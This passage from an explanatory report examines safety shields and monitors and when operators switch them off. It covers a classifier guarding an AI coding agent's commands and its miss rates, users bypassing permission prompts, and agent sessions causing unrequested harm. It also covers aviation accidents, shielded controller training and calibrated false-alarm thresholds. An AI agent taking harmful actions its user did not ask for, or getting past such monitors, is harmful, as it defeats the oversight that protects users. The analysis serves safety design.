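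In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands the testers saw. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for that test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, which may be why the classifier did better than on the 52 real cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81 per cent in an outside test, but the 128 scenarios were ambiguous, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use.

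Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic's engineers describe auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise bypass prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

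### Missing pairs of figures

No case here has data on both false alarms and switching off. The Uber record shows which layers the engineers weakened or turned off, but not how often false alarms had occurred. The X-62A pilots reportedly never took over, but there is no count of automatic trips. Anthropic has published how often users bypass prompts, but not how many of the prompts were unneeded. For the classifier, it has published a false-positive rate, but not the share of users who leave auto mode because of mistaken blocks.

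Anthropic could fill this gap more easily than Uber or the Air Force, because its systems can record both the classifier's decisions and the mode of each session. It could randomly assign users to slightly stricter or looser classifiers and compare how many in each group switch to the bypass mode. Because the agent handles most mistaken blocks without the user, Anthropic would also need to count how often users had to step in.

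## What keeps a shield switched on, and when should people be able to switch it off?

A designer who wants operators to leave a shield on can reduce its mistaken interventions, make the remaining ones gentler, and build an off switch that doesn't leave the shield off by accident. Researchers have tested the first two approaches, mostly in simulators, but they have tested hardly any off switches. Removing the off switch altogether isn't safe, because a shield with a faulty sensor can itself cause an accident.

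### Better information and more ways out

A shield with better information, or more ways to escape, can intervene later without reducing safety. In the corridor experiments, a filter given the tyres' true grip completed every trial, and in the braking example the shield took over 9 m later when the car could also swerve. This takes extra engineering, since someone has to verify every added sensor and backup manoeuvre.

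### Training the controller with its shield

If engineers add a shield only after training, its corrections can take the controller into situations it never learned to handle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem for vision-language-action models, which learn from demonstrations. When a correction moves the robot away from the demonstrated behaviour, the model may propose worse actions that need correcting too. The paper's remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations.

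The alternative is to keep the shield on during training, so the controller learns to work with it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports better final performance and less chatter with this method. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter made heavy corrections to a drifting vehicle's path early in training and fewer later. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in operation, so the controller learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

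A controller trained this way may come to depend on its shield. To test this, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to balance a simulated pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, using 88 set-ups with ten random starting points each. They then ran each controller 100 times with its shield on and 100 times with it off.

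The table shows some of the docking results for one learning algorithm and a shield that switches to a backup. "Simulated" means the monitor simulated the rescue at each step, and "precomputed" means it checked a safe set computed in advance.

| Task and monitor | Penalty for each intervention in training? | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, simulated | No | 92% | 34% |
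| 2D, simulated | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 2D, precomputed | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D, precomputed | Yes | 88% | 89% |
| 3D, simulated | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D, simulated | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some controllers came to depend heavily on the shield and others did not, even within one set-up where only the random starting point differed. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

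The penalty had a much larger effect on how often the shield acted. With the precomputed monitor in the 2D task, the shield intervened in about 242 of the 349 steps in an average run for controllers trained without a penalty, and in about one of 710 steps for those trained with one. The penalised controllers therefore took twice as long to dock.

Docking rates also understate how much the controllers depend on the shield. In the same set-up, the unpenalised controllers still docked 83 per cent of the time without their shield, but they broke the speed limits in about 155 of 230 steps.

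Controllers depended most on the shield when its corrections were recorded during training as if the controller had chosen them. With one of the two learning algorithms, pendulum controllers trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the shield on, but an average of 65 with it off.

Hamilton and colleagues found that abrupt switching, with a precomputed monitor, was the best kind of shield to train with, because it leaves the controller free to explore until the last moment. This seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' argument for AutoSafe, the blending design, that hard overrides hide the difference between a bad proposal and a worse one. A penalty may explain part of the disagreement, since with one the learner at least gets a signal that its proposal was unsafe, even though the shield replaced it.

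*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind a filter can still reach the best performance possible within the safety limits. That result assumes the filter stays on in service, so it does not contradict the finding about dependence. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that controllers for a cart-pole and a small four-rotor aircraft kept their machines much less steady when the team removed both the shield and the penalty for interventions. Because the team removed them together, the test can't separate their effects.

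An operator who switches off a shield may be left with a controller that was never safe without it. Before providing an off switch, engineers need to test the controller without its shield, as Hamilton and colleagues did.

### Choosing a false-alarm rate in advance

Engineers often set an alarm threshold by trial and error. Conformal prediction lets them choose an acceptable false-alarm rate first and then calculate the threshold from examples. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that uses the highest danger score in each successful run.

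Suppose a robot completes 20 successful runs, and the four largest of the 20 highest scores are 3.1, 3.4, 3.9 and 4.6. The engineer wants to interrupt at most 10 per cent of successful runs. With *n* runs and an acceptable rate *δ*, the threshold is the score in position

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *δ*), rounded up

counting from the smallest. Here *k* is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so the threshold is 3.9.

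If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last among all 21 runs. It exceeds 3.9 only if it ranks first or second, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/21, or 9.5 per cent. If the engineer instead chose the score that 10 per cent of the 20 runs exceeded, the threshold would be 3.4 and the chance of a false alarm would be 3/21, or 14 per cent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for sample size and therefore calls its false-alarm level approximate.

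The threshold calculation has to use whole runs, because successive scores within a run resemble each other. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does this to limit the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. A single threshold for the whole run can be too cautious, since a score that is normal while a robot grips an object might be suspicious while it waits. *SAFE* (2025) therefore varies the threshold during the run, following the scores usually seen in successful runs.

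The 9.5 per cent is an average over many sets of 20 runs, but an engineer has only one. By the same ranking argument, about 39 per cent of monitors calibrated this way would have a true false-alarm rate above 10 per cent, and about 7 per cent would have a rate above 20 per cent. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found this spread in experiments, where many individual monitors missed the target they met on average. With 200 runs, nearly half of the monitors would still exceed 10 per cent, but very few would exceed it by much.

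Low false-alarm rates require many more calibration runs. For a robot that completes 20 successful runs a day, one false alarm a month is one in 600 runs. The formula gives no usable threshold for that rate with fewer than 599 calibration runs.

Calibrating a monitor on successful runs doesn't limit how many failures it misses, and the monitor may miss most of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore reports both the share of failures that a monitor catches and the share of successful runs that it doesn't flag.

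### When conditions change

The ranking argument fails if new runs differ from the calibration runs. Suppose dimmer lighting adds 0.8 to every score. A run now exceeds 3.9 if it would have exceeded 3.1 in the old light, and the chance of that is 4/21, or 19 per cent. The false-alarm rate has doubled although the robot is working just as well as before. If the change lowered the scores instead, the monitor would raise fewer false alarms and miss more failures.

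*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons why the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in service. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found, more encouragingly, that its monitor's scores on successful runs stayed similar when the robot attempted new tasks, which suggests that the old threshold would still work. Engineers would have to check this again for other tasks.

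Fresh data can keep a guarantee up to date. Lamaakal and colleagues designed a drift-monitoring system that works this way, but its guarantee covers missed problems, not false alarms.

### Monitors for long runs

Each check gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm, and a conformal threshold accounts for the repeated checks only in runs no longer than those in the calibration set.

The evidence score that Cao, Wu and colleagues use works for runs of any length and needs no calibration runs. Their monitor treats the score, which starts at 1, as a gambler's stake and bets that the learned danger estimate will rise. After each step it multiplies the score by

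1 + *λ* × (change in the danger estimate)

where *λ* is the size of the bet, which the monitor must fix before it sees the change. If *λ* is 2, a rise of 0.1 multiplies the score by 1.2 and a fall of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8. One rise followed by one fall leaves the score slightly lower, at 0.96, but 17 rises in a row take it past 20 and trigger the alarm.

If the learned function is valid, its value doesn't rise on average, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The average score therefore never exceeds 1, even if the monitor stops each run as soon as the score reaches 20. If more than 5 per cent of runs reached 20, those runs alone would push the average above 1. The 5 per cent limit therefore holds however long the run lasts, a result known as Ville's inequality.

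A related method directly limits unneeded interventions, although researchers have applied it to language models, not machines. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) estimate after each word or word fragment how likely the finished answer is to be safe. Their filter blocks any continuation that would lower this estimated probability below a threshold *c*.

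Suppose that 950 of 1,000 answers would be safe without the filter, and that *c* is 30 per cent. Among the answers whose probability falls below 30 per cent at some point, at least 70 per cent would have ended badly. Only 50 answers end badly in total, so at most 50 ÷ 0.7, or about 71, can fall below the threshold. At most 21 of those would have been safe, so the filter disturbs no more than 2.3 per cent of the safe answers. If *p* is the share of answers that are safe without the filter, the general limit is

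*c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

Raising *c* to 80 per cent blocks more dangerous answers but raises the limit to 21 per cent. The formula assumes the filter uses the true probabilities. A real filter uses estimates, which can invalidate the limit, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold from safe examples with a conformal method.

### Filters that follow the driver

Even a correct intervention can annoy people if it is abrupt. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two shields in a racing simulator to see whether drivers preferred gentler corrections. The paper notes that some lane-keeping systems bounce a car between the lane markings, and drivers switch them off even though they prevent lane departures.

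Both shields used the same neural network to estimate how much safety margin each command would leave. The "last-resort" shield waited until the margin was gone and then took over completely. The "human-centred" filter looked for the command closest to the driver's own that met this condition:

margin after the command ≥ *γ* × margin now

With *γ* set to 0.7, a driver with a margin of 2 m could use at most 0.6 m of it in one step, which lasts a thirtieth of a second. The filter treats the steering and pedal inputs as the driver's intention and changes them as little as it can, without inferring where the driver wants to go.

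Eighty-three volunteers drove a simulated racing car around the Silverstone circuit against one opponent. They drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with any help assigned to their group, and five more minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 had the human-centred filter, 29 had the last-resort shield and 25 had no help. Everyone knew they might receive help in that session, but not which kind.

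The human-centred filter was active for 30 per cent of the session, compared with 20 per cent for the last-resort shield, but its average change to the driver's input was about 40 per cent smaller. Although the filter intervened more often, drivers who used it felt more in control and found the drive smoother than those with the last-resort shield. They were also more satisfied than drivers with the last-resort shield or no help.

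Drivers using the filter also left the track or crashed far less often than unassisted drivers. The last-resort shield was about as safe, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

Oh and colleagues have weaker evidence for their conclusion that the filter doesn't reduce drivers' sense of control compared with no filter. Unassisted drivers gave higher average ratings for control. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with groups of 25 to 29 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The team also chose *γ* partly by trying out the filter themselves, and the simulator didn't reproduce the physical jolts of abrupt braking. The study measured opinions after ten minutes, so it doesn't show whether drivers would keep the filter on for months.

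Assisted drivers may also have come to rely too much on the help. In the last session, when no one had help, drivers from both assisted groups became slower while the unassisted group kept improving. These differences were not significant either, but they raise the same concern as the controllers that depended on their shields, which is that a person who has learned to drive with a filter may be less safe when it is off.

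Both filters displayed arrows showing how they were changing the driver's input, so we can't tell from the study whether the arrows helped. The arrows appeared only during an intervention. Oh and colleagues propose adding earlier cues so the driver can correct the problem first, but they have not tested this. Auto GCAS already gives pilots such a cue with its converging chevrons.

### Designing the off switch

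Even a shield that intervenes gently and accurately will sometimes get in the way, so designers also need to decide what happens when someone switches it off. Several features could limit how much protection is lost, but no published trial appears to have assigned operators to different kinds of off switch.

| Feature | Example | Evidence that it keeps protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling one intervention | Auto GCAS | No known figures on how often pilots use it |
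| Reduced protection instead of none | Auto GCAS's mode for low-level flying | No known figures on use |
| Automatic return | EU speed assistance; recommended for terrain alerts | Restores protection by design, but people may switch it off every time |
| Visible status | White lamp for silenced terrain alerts in Alaska | Pilots still flew with the alerts off |
| Reviewed log of deactivations | Warning computers recorded the hours, which investigators read after a crash | No known test of regular review |

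A timer that turns alerts back on automatically limits how long they stay off when someone forgets to restore them. Suppose a pilot needs ten minutes of silence for a landing, forgets to restore the alerts one time in ten, and the next check is six hours later. The alerts are then off for an average of 46 minutes per use (10 + 0.1 × 360). A 15-minute timer would cut that to 15 minutes, but it would not help if she needed silence for the whole flight.

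A log could show managers which of these is happening. A monthly report on the Cessna that crashed near Saint Mary's would probably have shown, long before the crash, that its alerts were usually off. If the log also recorded where and when pilots pressed the switch, managers could see whether one airport or one altitude rule caused most of the switch-offs.

If managers review the log to punish people, operators may silence the alarm in a way that leaves no record, such as putting tape over a speaker. Air traffic controllers already avoid suppressing alerts because they fear blame. Operators have less reason to bypass the log if the review leads to better thresholds.

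### When the automatic function is wrong

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight computers twice pushed the nose down. The Airbus A330 had been in no danger until then. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

The aircraft has three units that supply data such as the angle at which the wings meet the air. One of them began to send brief spikes of wildly wrong data. The flight computers normally filtered out such spikes, but not when one unit sent several 1.2 seconds apart. These spikes triggered the protection against stalling, which lowered the nose.

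The captain pulled back on his control stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. The protection had no off switch, so pilots could disable it only by switching off flight computers or data units. Airbus later redesigned the software and gave crews a procedure for shutting down a faulty unit. The false intervention put people in hospital, but the investigators knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

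Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in each case a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly lowered the nose because one sensor wrongly showed that it was too high. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle acceptably near a stall, so it wasn't strictly a shield, but it could move the controls without the pilot's consent.

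The official investigations describe several ways in which pilots could oppose MCAS:

- **Pulling back on the control column** did not stop it, although on earlier 737s this stopped other automatic nose-down adjustments.
- **Pressing the electric trim switches** on the column stopped it temporarily and could raise the nose again, but MCAS could restart five seconds after the pilot released them.
- **Using two cutout switches** stopped it for good, but they also disabled the pilots' electric trim and left only a hand-turned wheel.

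The Indonesian investigators' final report (2019) shows how much depended on whether the pilots recognised the fault. A different crew had the same problem on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The crew of Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times but never used those switches. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. Flight data show that electric trim was working again shortly before the last MCAS activation, which implies that the crew had switched it back on.

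A timer that restores terrain alerts is useful because the pilot's reason for silencing them has usually passed. MCAS's automatic return made the danger worse because the broken sensor was still broken five seconds later. The redesigned MCAS, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column.

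### Deciding who should have the switch

Whether an operator should be able to cancel an intervention depends on how well that person can tell right interventions from wrong ones in the time available. Let

- *p* be the share of interventions that are right, which is the positive predictive value
- *W* be the harm from a wrong intervention that the operator could prevent by cancelling it
- *M* be the harm from a hazard that the shield would have stopped
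- *g* be the chance that the operator cancels a wrong intervention in time
- *b* be the chance that the operator cancels a right one.

Letting the operator cancel interventions reduces expected harm when

(1 − *p*) × *g* × *W* > *p* × *b* × *M*

The earlier example of a rare hazard had 36 false alarms and 0.99 true ones per 1,000 hours. Suppose each alarm led to an intervention, and a missed hazard does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong intervention. Even if operators cancel every wrong intervention, letting them cancel does more harm than good if they also cancel more than about one in 28 of the right ones.

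If a wrong intervention were 100 times as harmful as in that example, the 36 wrong interventions would do more harm than the single hazard. The shield would be dangerous even if nobody switched it off, and engineers would need to redesign or remove it rather than just add an off switch.

Switching the shield off completely is harder to justify, because the operator loses the correct interventions along with the wrong ones. With the original figures, switching it off makes sense only if the operator would handle more than about 96 per cent of the hazards without help. A pilot flying low might do so in clear weather but would not in cloud. This supports letting pilots silence terrain alerts briefly while they can see the ground, but not giving them a switch that stays off when the weather changes.

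People don't always have time to make this judgement. The Qantas captain could tell that the aircraft was not stalling, but he had only moments to act. The aircraft's other two data units were giving correct readings, so better software could have rejected the false ones before the nose dropped. An automatic comparison is usually faster than a person at catching an error that a second sensor can expose. If nothing can expose the error in time, designers can still reduce *W* by limiting how strongly and how often the shield may act, as the redesign of MCAS did.

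If the operator may be unconscious, like the student in the F-16, the shield has to act without asking for permission.

Switching off a shield may also endanger people other than the person who does it. A patient who silences an insulin pump mainly risks her own health, but Uber's engineers put other road users at risk when they delayed their car's braking. When other people bear the risk, the argument is stronger for requiring a second person, outside the team that finds the interventions annoying, to approve any lasting deactivation.

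It is usually safer to switch off a learned controller and keep the shield on. Hamilton and colleagues' results support this, since some of their controllers docked successfully in 92 per cent of runs with the shield and only 34 per cent without it. But if the shield's sensor has failed, as happened on the 737 MAX, the operator must also be able to disconnect the shield without losing the controls needed to recover.
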